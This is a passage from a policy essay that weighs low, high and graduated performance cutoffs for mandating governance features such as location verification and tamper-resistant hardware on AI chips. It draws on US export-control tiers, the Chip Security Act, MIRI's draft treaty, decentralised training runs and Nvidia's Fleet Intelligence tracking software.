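A limit this tight is much easier to reach by pooling chips below the cutoff. It would take 53 chips just under a TPP of 4,800 to reach the 16-H100 limit, or 159 chips just under 1,600, which is about 20 servers with eight chips each. In a cluster that small, the costs of power and breakdowns hardly matter. To reveal such clusters through governance features alone, governments would need a cutoff far below 1,600, which would put the features on many cheap chips, where the added cost is hardest to absorb.

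The draft treaty relies on inspections, sales records and whistleblowers instead. Under it, countries would also make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of chips above one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues think secure hardware features could later let governments monitor chips without gathering them in declared facilities, but they expect the features to take two to five years to develop.

Other proposals use much larger numbers, but for clusters and training runs rather than single chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) outlines a way to pause dangerous training worldwide and gives 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations for a training run as examples of possible triggers. The cluster figure equals about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate, more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit. *Hardware-Level Governance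 of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same cluster figure, along with a network speed of 100 gigabits per second, for reporting by cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Ansari also points out that export controls assume governments can stop a buyer from combining weaker chips, but provide no means of doing so. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to do this in March 2023. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, which inspectors could later check against the developer's training records. Governments would also monitor the supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips. The proposal covers large quantities of specialised machine-learning chips and excludes consumer devices. It gives no TPP cutoff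 because BIS had not yet defined TPP.

Aarne and Petrie, who propose secure hardware to enforce rules on what a chip may compute, also decline to name a cutoff, because they think it depends on the goals of the agreement and the technology available at the time. But they suggest a comparatively low cutoff for registering data-centre chips that lack the hardware. A registry costs little to run, and governments could use it to extend oversight if weaker chips turned out to be more dangerous than expected. This is a good argument for broad registration, but a weaker one for building new circuits into every registered chip.

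### Home computers and gaming cards

A low line could cover people's home computers, but a cluster limit mostly avoids this. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a household would need 48 to 160 ordinary PCs to match 16 H100s. A cutoff for each chip doesn't avoid the problem, because the RTX 5090, a consumer chip, has a higher TPP than the A100 that companies used for training a few years ago. A low line would need an exemption for consumer products, which would be safe only if nobody could train a powerful model on the exempt machines.

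The Agora run is the best evidence that they could train a model. Over 40 days, 330 machines helped train one with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, the model learned almost as well as one trained in a data centre. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages, so that no contributor had to hold all of it, and compressed the data passing between stages to about a hundredth of its size. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, more than twice the level at which MIRI's treaty would require monitoring.

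The pool was still small. The speed and efficiency that Avraham and colleagues report imply that it had the peak performance of about 41 H100s and did the work of about 26. To do the work of 10,000, it would have to be nearly 400 times as large, even if it lost no more efficiency. Each contributor would need a good internet connection, since the team settled on a minimum of 200 megabits per second. A project that recruits strangers over the internet would also be hard to keep secret.

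*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run, in which a model with 72 billion parameters was trained over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, that took nearly half of the 10²⁴ operations at which MIRI's ban would begin. But the run has limited relevance to home computers, because each participant had eight of Nvidia's B200s. These are data-centre chips more powerful than the H100, and any of the cutoffs discussed here would have covered them.

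Most researchers who have studied the question doubt that home computers can catch up. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest internet-trained models had used about 1,000 times less computing power than leading models such as Grok 4. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil said that training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. Aarne and Petrie think it is unlikely ever to become feasible, though Agora gives some reason to doubt that forecast. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research into decentralised training, which suggests that its drafters are also less sure.

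Scattered data centres are a more serious problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteers who train a model over the internet from large companies that link several of their own sites, as Google has done for its Gemini models. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that companies could train leading models this way at sites with a few hundred megawatts of spare power each. Smaller institutions would find it harder. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists firewalls, incompatible software and different types of GPU among the obstacles to pooling machines from many universities. The possibility of training across scattered sites is a reason to cover more data-centre chips, wherever they are, and exempting home computers would not interfere with that.

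Someone could also buy gaming cards in bulk and install them in a warehouse to avoid slow home connections. On TPP alone, 44,000 RTX 5080s would match 10,000 H100s. In practice the buyer would need about twice as many, because Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed in the more precise mode that developers normally use for training. Each card also has only 16 gigabytes of memory and no direct high-speed link to the others.

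Aarne and Petrie conclude that governments could probably exempt consumer cards if they took reasonable steps to prevent stockpiling. A buyer who wanted a large share of the supply would be easy to spot, and officials could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a small tax on features such as high-bandwidth networking, which few gamers need. These measures should work against an order for 88,000 cards. They would do much less to enforce a limit as low as MIRI's, which a buyer could reach with 71 RTX 5080s, no more than a large gaming café might order.

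## The case for a high line or no mandate

Chipmakers already oppose mandates that would cover far fewer products than a low cutoff would. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, which applies only to exported chips. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

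Much of the reasoning against any mandate also supports a high line, which would require features only on the most powerful chips. A line at a TPP of 21,000, for example, the level at which BIS starts to presume that it will refuse exports to China, would cover Nvidia's B200 (about 36,000) but not the H100 or H200 (about 15,800). Opponents of broader coverage warn that each added product gives attackers another target, that nobody has tried the mechanisms at scale, and that foreign buyers may turn to chips without them. They can also point out that companies have begun to offer tracking tools without a law requiring them.

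### Each product is another target

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a commentary from a free-market think tank, argues that location verification would give attackers new openings in two places. One is the chip's trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects keys and data even if the operating system is compromised. CSET recommends new firmware that would use this area to prove the chip's identity, but R Street objects that connecting the area to the network would endanger the data inside.

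The other is the set of trusted servers that time the replies. CSET estimates that a worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 of them. An attacker could flood them with traffic or delay their messages. Delays would mostly cause false alarms, because a slow reply can make a chip look farther away than it is but can't make it look closer.

The more products a law covers, the more firmware someone has to write and keep secure. Extending a mandate that began with the B200 to the H100, the A100 and the L4 would add three older generations of Nvidia hardware. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that opposes encryption backdoors, warns that old chips could keep their flaws after the rules had changed, adding to the work of security teams that already struggle with ageing products. Owners of cheaper chips also tend to have no security team.

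The Center compares the Act with the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while leaving the government a way to read them. A year later, an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in this access method, and only one commercial phone used the chip.

CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, answers that Clipper let officials decrypt private messages, which location verification does not do. It adds that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would weaken that second assurance by letting Commerce keep a record of where each covered chip is and who uses it, and by requiring companies to supply the information.

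R Street also overstates the danger of opening the isolated area to outsiders, because Nvidia's chips already send proofs from their secure hardware over the internet. In Nvidia's remote attestation service, a chip signs measurements of its state, and software on the server sends them to Nvidia, which checks them against expected values. New code in such a sensitive place could still have bugs.

The harm a bug could do depends on the feature. An attacker who breaks a feature that only reports a chip's location may expose the location or stop the reports, but breaking a kill switch would let the attacker shut down the chip, which might be in use at a hospital. The June amendment leaves out kill switches and does not direct Commerce to require anything else that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

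The Center had some reason to fear that more would follow, since the original Senate bill directed Commerce and the Defense Department to study ways of modifying smuggled chips. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, has since said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. Someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. A fault in that system could halt lawful work on every covered chip, so the security case for a high line is much stronger for Foster's plan than for location checks.

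### Limits and costs of the checks

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in October 2026, compares five ways of locating a chip: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Feldgoise said that a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to the CSET study, only in-person inspections and timed signals currently meet all four criteria.

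The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of inspections and timed signals. Inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a follow-up because timed signals have serious limits.

One limit of location verification is its accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but R Street notes that a smuggler could put chips in places where the estimates are ambiguous.

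A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Supporters of location checks mostly accept this. Feldgoise describes the checks as a way to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, and says that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter.

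The export-control line also covers some chips that have no trusted execution environment, which is a more awkward problem. The H100 was the first Nvidia GPU to have one that protects work on the GPU. The A100 and the L4 fall under 3A090 too, but CSET's recommended firmware method would not work on them. Software alone could sign their replies, although R Street, summarising CSET, calls that the cheapest and least secure option. New circuits would be the most secure option but would not help with chips already in use. A mandate for timed signals would therefore be easier to apply if it began with the H100 generation. The Act avoids the problem by allowing inspections and attestations instead.

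Cost is a weaker argument for a high line, at least among data-centre chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that favours location verification. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. By comparison, 10,000 H100s cost around $300 million. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, so the system might not need its own.

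The IAPS figures leave out the staff who would follow up alerts. Server costs would also change little if a law covered ten chip models instead of one, provided they sat in the same data centres, whereas the cost of writing and maintaining firmware would rise with each generation. (Phones and other small devices raise different cost problems.)

The trade groups' request for testing has had some effect. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to assess possible mechanisms and their costs, consult the industry, and then require only techniques that were feasible on the day the Act became law.

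Foster's account also weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. Foster is not neutral, but his account is consistent with the software Nvidia now promotes to its customers. It also concerns only whether Nvidia could build the checks. A smuggler with physical control of a server will try to defeat them, and a small trial with cooperative customers would provide little evidence about whether the checks could withstand such attempts.

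### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

Foreign customers may not want a chip that reports to an American company or government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects some countries to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones, if governance features make American chips less secure or slower. This is a reason to set a high line, because Chinese companies compete more closely with mid-range American chips than with the best ones. Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese accelerator in 2025, had a TPP of about 12,500 by common estimates, not far below the H100's but only about a third of the B200's. A customer who objected to tracking could more easily replace an H100 with a Chinese chip than a B200.

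The best-known evidence comes from China, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia designed this chip, a weaker relative of the H100, for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features on exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote in August that GPUs should never have them, because hackers could exploit them. He did not object to optional software that users control. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

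Although the H20 had no mandated tracking feature, a proposal in Congress was enough to give China grounds for suspicion. That helps the industry's case, but it also suggests that leaving features off a chip won't necessarily reassure the Chinese government, which has its own reasons to favour domestic suppliers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the American decision to allow H200 sales did not appear to alter China's push to make its own chips.

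Chinese companies have been less hostile than their government. Faisal reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, more than a year after the backdoor accusations. Other Chinese companies have paid smugglers for chips they could not buy legally. Both facts suggest that these companies value performance highly, but neither shows how they would react to a chip that actually reported its location.

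China's reaction may also be a poor guide to how buyers in Malaysia, the Gulf or Europe would respond, and their response matters more for a law about chips sent to third countries. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei remained far behind American companies in quality and scale, which would make switching to its chips costly. Governance features could even attract some buyers if they came with looser export rules. A company that now waits months for a licence might accept location checks in return for faster delivery.

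### The waiver

Huizenga's amendment makes a concession to the worry about lost sales. The Secretary of Commerce would have to assess every year how foreign chips compare with the American chips the Act covers, and could waive any of the Act's requirements. A waiver would depend on three findings:

- the security mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- requiring them is inconsistent with national security;
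- Commerce's existing export powers have not dealt adequately with the volume of foreign chips that lack the mechanisms.

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. At least 30 days before using the waiver, Commerce would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis justifying it.

Lost sales alone would not be enough for a waiver. If a Malaysian cloud company switched to Huawei, Commerce would first have to consider using its ordinary export powers, perhaps to restrict foreign chips that depend on American technology. The amendment does not define a sufficient volume of foreign chips, so a Secretary who wanted to use the waiver would have some freedom.

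The best cutoff depends partly on whether Commerce could waive the requirements for some chips and keep them for others. The wording allows a waiver of "any requirements" but does not mention particular products. If Commerce could exempt only the chips that face serious foreign competition, it could use the waiver to raise the cutoff as rivals improved. If it had to treat all covered chips alike, competition in the middle of the covered range could also end the requirements for the most powerful chips.

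### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the main example of a tool that might make a mandate unnecessary. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software that data-centre operators could use to monitor their GPUs. According to Wccftech, it was free and could show which country a chip was in.

To use it, a customer installs a small program on each server. The program collects data on temperature, power, faults and network links and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. It cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the code so that customers can check what it collects. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses this data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

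Fleet Intelligence has a higher line than 3A090. It runs only on Nvidia's three latest generations of data-centre GPUs. On the two newest, it also offers attestation, in which the chip uses a built-in key to prove that it is genuine and its firmware is unaltered.

| Nvidia generation | Example | Covered by 3A090 | Fleet Intelligence | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes | No | No |
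| Ada Lovelace | L4 | Yes | No | No |
| Hopper | H100 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without attestation, Nvidia has to rely more on what the customer's server reports about an H100. This seems to be a limit of the product, since H100s can prove their identity in other software and did so in the location-verification demonstration.

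In November 2026 Nvidia began to make the tool less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On November 30 Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States, but gave no start date. It will also continue its own on-site checks of customers.

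A company can introduce such a tool faster than Congress can pass a law, and can change it when customers find problems. Fleet Intelligence also doesn't require new firmware in the chip's most sensitive area. But a dishonest customer can more easily remove a program that the customer installs, or feed it false data, and CSET found that inventory software in general was not secure enough to verify a chip's location. Attestation and timed replies would help if Nvidia applied both to every chip it tracked.

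Coverage is still small. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, while Tavenner cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that the technology already exists and that only a mandatory, standard requirement to use it is missing. Nvidia's timing gives this some support, since it announced the new requirement while congressional leaders were deciding whether to put the Act in the defence bill.

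Nvidia's requirement also doesn't cover some of the companies that smuggle chips. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. A shell company that never rents out computing power is not a neocloud, so Nvidia does not require it to install anything. The Act would require a security mechanism on the chips before they reached the shell company, and on comparable chips from Nvidia's American competitors.

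## The case for graduated requirements

A graduated scheme gives each duty its own cutoff, so that more powerful chips carry more duties. The arguments for a low line and for a high line both assume a single cutoff for all duties, even though governance features vary widely in cost and risk. Recording who bought a chip takes a seller a few minutes. A location check needs software for the chip and servers to time its replies. Tamper-resistant hardware, which blocks an owner's attempts to disable a feature or erases the chip's keys when someone opens the package, has to be part of the design long before the first sale.

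Graduated requirements answer some of the worries on each side. Sales records could reveal a developer buying tens of thousands of weaker chips to pool them, even if those chips had no governance features. Keeping these records also adds no code to the chips, so it gives attackers no new way into them, although the database of buyers would need protection.

Graduated requirements also add fewer duties at each cutoff. With a single cutoff at 4,800, a one-point increase in TPP, from 4,799 to 4,800, takes a chip from no duties to all of them. If the weaker chip already needs a sales record, the only extra duty for the stronger one might be a location check.

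### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is an illustration, and nobody has proposed these exact steps. The steps at 1,600 and 4,800 come from 3A090, and the step at 21,000 comes from the January 2026 policy on exports to China. For simplicity, the ladder ignores performance density and covers only data-centre chips.

| TPP | Duty | Example | TPP of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | None | Nvidia T4 (2018) | 1,040 |
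| 1,600 or more, below 4,800 | The seller records the buyer and reports large orders | Nvidia L4 (2023) | 1,940 |
| 4,800 or more, below 21,000 | Sales record and location checks | Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,800 |
| 21,000 or more | Sales record, location checks and tamper-resistant hardware | Nvidia B200 (2024) | 36,000 |

The L4 falls below the step that requires location checks, which is appropriate because it lacks the trusted execution environment that CSET's recommended check would use. The A100 lacks one too, but its TPP of about 5,000 puts it above the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 4,800 to 6,000 would exempt the A100, but also every future chip in that range. It would be simpler to let owners of older chips use inspections instead.

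No chips would be on the top step at first, because the hardware requirement could apply only to chips that companies design after the law passes. So the same requirements would apply to the B200 as to the H100.

If the graduated requirements also covered gaming cards, the RTX 5080 (3,600) would need a sales record and the RTX 5090 (6,700) would need location checks. A law could instead apply only the lightest requirement to gaming cards, and only for bulk orders. The records would then include a warehouse operator who bought 1,000 cards but not a household that bought one.

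### Tiers in US rules and bills

US trade rules already treat chips differently by performance, though the tiers mostly decide how hard a chip is to sell abroad.

When BIS widened 3A090 in October 2023, it created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exception covers both gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more and data-centre chips in paragraph b of 3A090, such as AMD's MI210, which has a TPP of about 2,900 and a density of about 4. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes NAC as a notice requirement for chips just below the restricted threshold, which is true only of the data-centre chips.

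*Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the current procedure. At least 25 days before the first shipment to China or another country under a US arms embargo, the exporter sends BIS the chip's TPP, its density and a document showing how the company designs and markets it. BIS then has 25 days to confirm the licence exception or require a licence. One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same buyer, up to the quantity and value stated in it. BIS therefore learns who plans to buy the chips and how many, and can still stop the sale, but the notice does not help it find the chips afterwards.

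The January 2026 policy added a much higher tier. Its limits for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X (a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s). An applicant has to show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any remote users in China and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the policy to bring about 100 more applications a year. The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States, so an H200 shipped to China from Singapore still faces a presumption of denial.

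That condition connects the policy to a tariff. In a proclamation of January 14, 2026, White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), President Trump imposed a 25% duty on what he called a "very narrow category" of chips. Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) gives the two bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s;
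- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.

The H200 falls in the lower band and the MI325X in the upper one. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but those bound for China have to enter the United States for testing, so the government can collect 25% on each sale. Imports for American data centres, start-ups, research and several other uses are exempt.

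A chip can fall outside either of this tariff's bands by being too fast as well as too slow. If an H200 had memory bandwidth of 5,100 GB/s, the tariff would not apply to it. This design suits a tax on two known products, but it would make no sense for a safety rule, because a more powerful chip should not face lighter requirements.

The AI Overwatch Act has two classes of chip. In the version that Brian Mast offered as an amendment to the defence bill in June 2026, "covered" chips include everything in 3A090 and 4A090. They also include data-centre chips with memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more, or a combined figure of 1,700 GB/s or more, however low their TPP. "Restricted" chips are the covered chips that meet at least one of these tests:

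- a TPP of 21,000 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 21 or more;
- a first sale after January 1, 2026, and values that reach roughly the ordinary 3A090 thresholds.

Mast's amendment would require Commerce to refuse every licence to send restricted chips to China and other countries of concern. Commerce would also have to refuse licences for covered chips until two weeks after giving Congress a national AI strategy. After that, it could approve licences for covered chips, but it would have to send Congress each application at least 30 days beforehand, and Congress could block the sale. Commerce would also have to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" kept the buyer from helping the country's military or intelligence services. A governance feature might help Commerce certify this, though the amendment does not require one.

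Under the date test, the two classes would be nearly the same for new products. The L4 is a covered chip, but a chip with the same values launched in 2027 would be in the restricted class with the B200. New chips would fall in the lower class only if they qualified through bandwidth or similarity to a controlled product. Unless Commerce changed the values, the distinction would mainly separate old chips from new ones.

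The table shows how six chips fare under these schemes.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Export from the US to China under BIS's published rules | 2026 tariff | Mast's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 1,940 | 300 | Case-by-case review | No | Covered |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 1,790 | Notice, unless BIS requires a licence | No | Excluded |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case-by-case review | No | Covered |
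| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review | Yes | Covered |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review | Yes | Covered |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial | No | Restricted |

The controls do not get steadily stricter as performance rises. An exporter needs a licence for the L4 but may need only a notice for the RTX 5090, which has more than three times the TPP, because Nvidia sells the RTX 5090 for games. These schemes show that agencies can administer several tiers at once. They are weaker evidence for graduated governance features, since officials drew each tier for a different purpose.

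### Limits on totals

A developer can still collect many chips from a lower step. Some rules therefore add up the TPP of all the chips a buyer receives or a data centre uses, and increase the duties as the total rises.

The AI Diffusion Rule made the most extensive use of totals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, but never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Under the rule's allowance for small buyers, set out in BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), a buyer outside China and the other embargoed countries could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS's notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, described this as well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models.

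BIS counted shipments from all exporters to the same parent company, so a buyer could not get a second allowance through a subsidiary. Exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment with a combined TPP of 3.2 million, about 200 H100s. Buyers had to report when they used up the year's allowance.

Larger purchases generally needed a licence and counted towards a national quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's quota by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

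Chips bought by approved data-centre operators did not count against the host country's quota. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reports that an approved company from outside the closest allies could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years. In return it had to meet standards for data security, supply chains, staff and ownership, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) outlines.

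For 18 allies and partners, the lighter duties started at higher totals. JD Supra's *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands* describes an exception that required some buyers to promise not to pass the chips on to other countries. If the total TPP exceeded 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive that promise before the first shipment.

The November 2026 rule on remote access uses a total differently, applying it to rented computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a licence when a data centre provides companies based in China or another embargoed country with "significant" computing power, defined as an aggregate TPP above 12 million. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use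 to suggest products, are exempt.

An operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading the work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts linked data centres together, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The licence requirement can also begin after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Malaysia starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence even if it had no such customers when the chips arrived. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get one.

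The January 2026 policy also limits total exports to China, but the limit varies with American sales. For each product, the combined TPP that a company exports to China cannot exceed half the combined TPP it has shipped to customers for US use. The count starts at the product's launch, so a company that had sold 400,000 H200s in the United States could apply to send up to 200,000 to China.

Rules based on total performance deal with pooling more directly than any per-chip cutoff, but they still need a per-chip line to decide which chips to count. The remote-access rule covers only chips in 3A090 and related categories. A data centre could rent a Chinese company 100,000 chips with a TPP of 1,500 each, for a total of 150 million, and none of them would count towards the 12 million. The Diffusion Rule's allowance for small buyers counted even fewer chips, since it left out paragraph b of 3A090.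 A law that used totals to find hidden clusters would have to count weaker chips too, perhaps using the sales records that the lower steps of a ladder would create.

Counting also depends on accurate information about buyers. Under the Diffusion Rule, ten shell companies with no visible common owner could have claimed ten allowances, enough for 17,000 H100s a year. Location checks might have revealed that the chips were in one place. They would not help much with the remote-access rule, because its total depends on who rents the chips. To calculate that total, BIS needs either honest customer records from the data centre or a feature that reports on the chip's users, and such a feature would be much more intrusive than a location check.

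Designers cannot use a cutoff based on a cluster's total computing power to decide which circuits to build into a chip, because they do not know whether a buyer will install 8 chips or 80,000. If lawmakers wanted tamper-resistant circuits only in large clusters, they would have to require them in every chip that might end up in one. Cutoffs based on totals work better for requirements that can be added after the sale, such as registration, inspections and software.

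### Lighter controls in return for features

Graduated requirements could also reward companies that add a governance feature with looser export controls. Companies that do not want the feature could keep applying for licences.

BIS raised this possibility in October 2023, when it asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips to train AI models. Some chips with such protections could then be exempted from 3A090. In response, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined two mechanisms in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). A "fixed set" would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a preset group of other chips. "Offline licensing" would make a chip stop working unless it had a signed digital licence, which its owner would have to renew periodically.

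A fixed set, which would let a chip work closely with only a small group of others, would change what a performance cutoff has to do. A university abroad could use H100s limited in this way for research, but a company would struggle to train a leading model on a warehouse full of them. The company could still run many copies of a finished model, because that needs much less communication between groups. A fixed set is therefore a better reason to relax limits on training than limits on inference.

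The Chip Security Act is vaguer about the reward for adding governance features. The July 2025 draft lists looser controls as an aim, and the June 2026 amendment gives Commerce flexibility that could make the checks less burdensome. But neither version specifies which licences a company could avoid by adding a given feature. A company would probably want that in writing before spending money on secure hardware.

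Mast's amendment offers a clearer bargain, although it applies to companies rather than chips. A "trusted United States person" could send covered chips to data centres in many countries without the usual licences, as long as it or a subsidiary kept ownership and control of them. The company would have to secure its sites and networks, control remote access, screen customers, and submit to annual audits or attestations. It could not place most of its covered computing power outside the United States, and investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10% of the company. A location check would be one way for such a company to show an auditor that its chips were still where they should be.

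Officials already make similar bargains case by case. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the Trump administration has applied many of the Diffusion Rule's security conditions through individual deals, even though it dropped the rule. For example, the administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it authorised large sales to certain Middle Eastern countries. A published exemption would be more predictable than these deals, but would give BIS less room to adjust terms for a particular buyer.

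An exemption also needs a stronger feature than a mandate does. A smuggler who defeats the location check on a chip that also needed a licence has removed one of two safeguards. But if the check was the reason the chip needed no licence, it was the only safeguard, and the government may already be unable to recover the chip.

BIS would therefore need a way to test features before it accepted them. The independent laboratories in the January 2026 policy check a chip's performance, which is easier than testing whether a determined owner can break its security. FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment, offers a partial model. It has four security levels, with stronger physical protection at the higher ones, and accredited laboratories test products against them. An export rule could require a higher level for a more powerful chip, although an AI chip is far larger and more complex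 than most of the equipment these laboratories test.

### What extra steps cost

Each step in a ladder gives companies another cutoff to design under. On the illustrative ladder, a company planning a chip with a TPP of 22,000 could avoid the requirement for tamper-resistant hardware by cutting performance by about 5%. A company planning a chip with a TPP of 5,000 could keep a sales record instead of adding location checks by cutting performance by slightly more than 4%. Whether either cut was worthwhile would depend on the cost of the duty and how much customers would pay for the lost performance. Few companies would weaken a chip to avoid paperwork, so a low step that requires only records should cause little trouble. Companies are most likely to design under the step that requires new hardware, because that duty costs the most.

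Companies have a much stronger incentive to design chips just below a cutoff if it also determines export permission. Staying under a licensing cutoff may give a company access to a whole country's customers, while staying under a feature cutoff saves only the cost of the feature. Exempting chips with governance features from licensing reduces this incentive, because the company can then sell its faster chip to those customers.

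Graduated requirements also make chips harder to classify. When BIS asked for comments on its 2022 rules, one commenter complained that only a small circle of experts could fully understand them, and that others might block legal sales out of caution. Another warned that companies would have to analyse or mark tens of millions of items. In its October 2023 Federal Register notice, BIS rejected the first complaint but rewrote 3A090 to make the calculations simpler. The same notice created the NAC exception and added a second paragraph to 3A090, so exporters had a simpler calculation but more categories to check the result against.

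Adding measures to a rule creates more work than adding steps. A company that knows its chip's TPP can find the chip's place on the illustrative ladder in seconds. Under Mast's amendment, it would also need the chip's density, memory and interconnect bandwidth, intended market and date of first sale. Factories would have the most difficulty because they often don't know the TPP of a customer's chip. The transistor estimate that BIS accepts from them can support a yes-or-no answer, but it is too crude to show which of two steps with different requirements applies.

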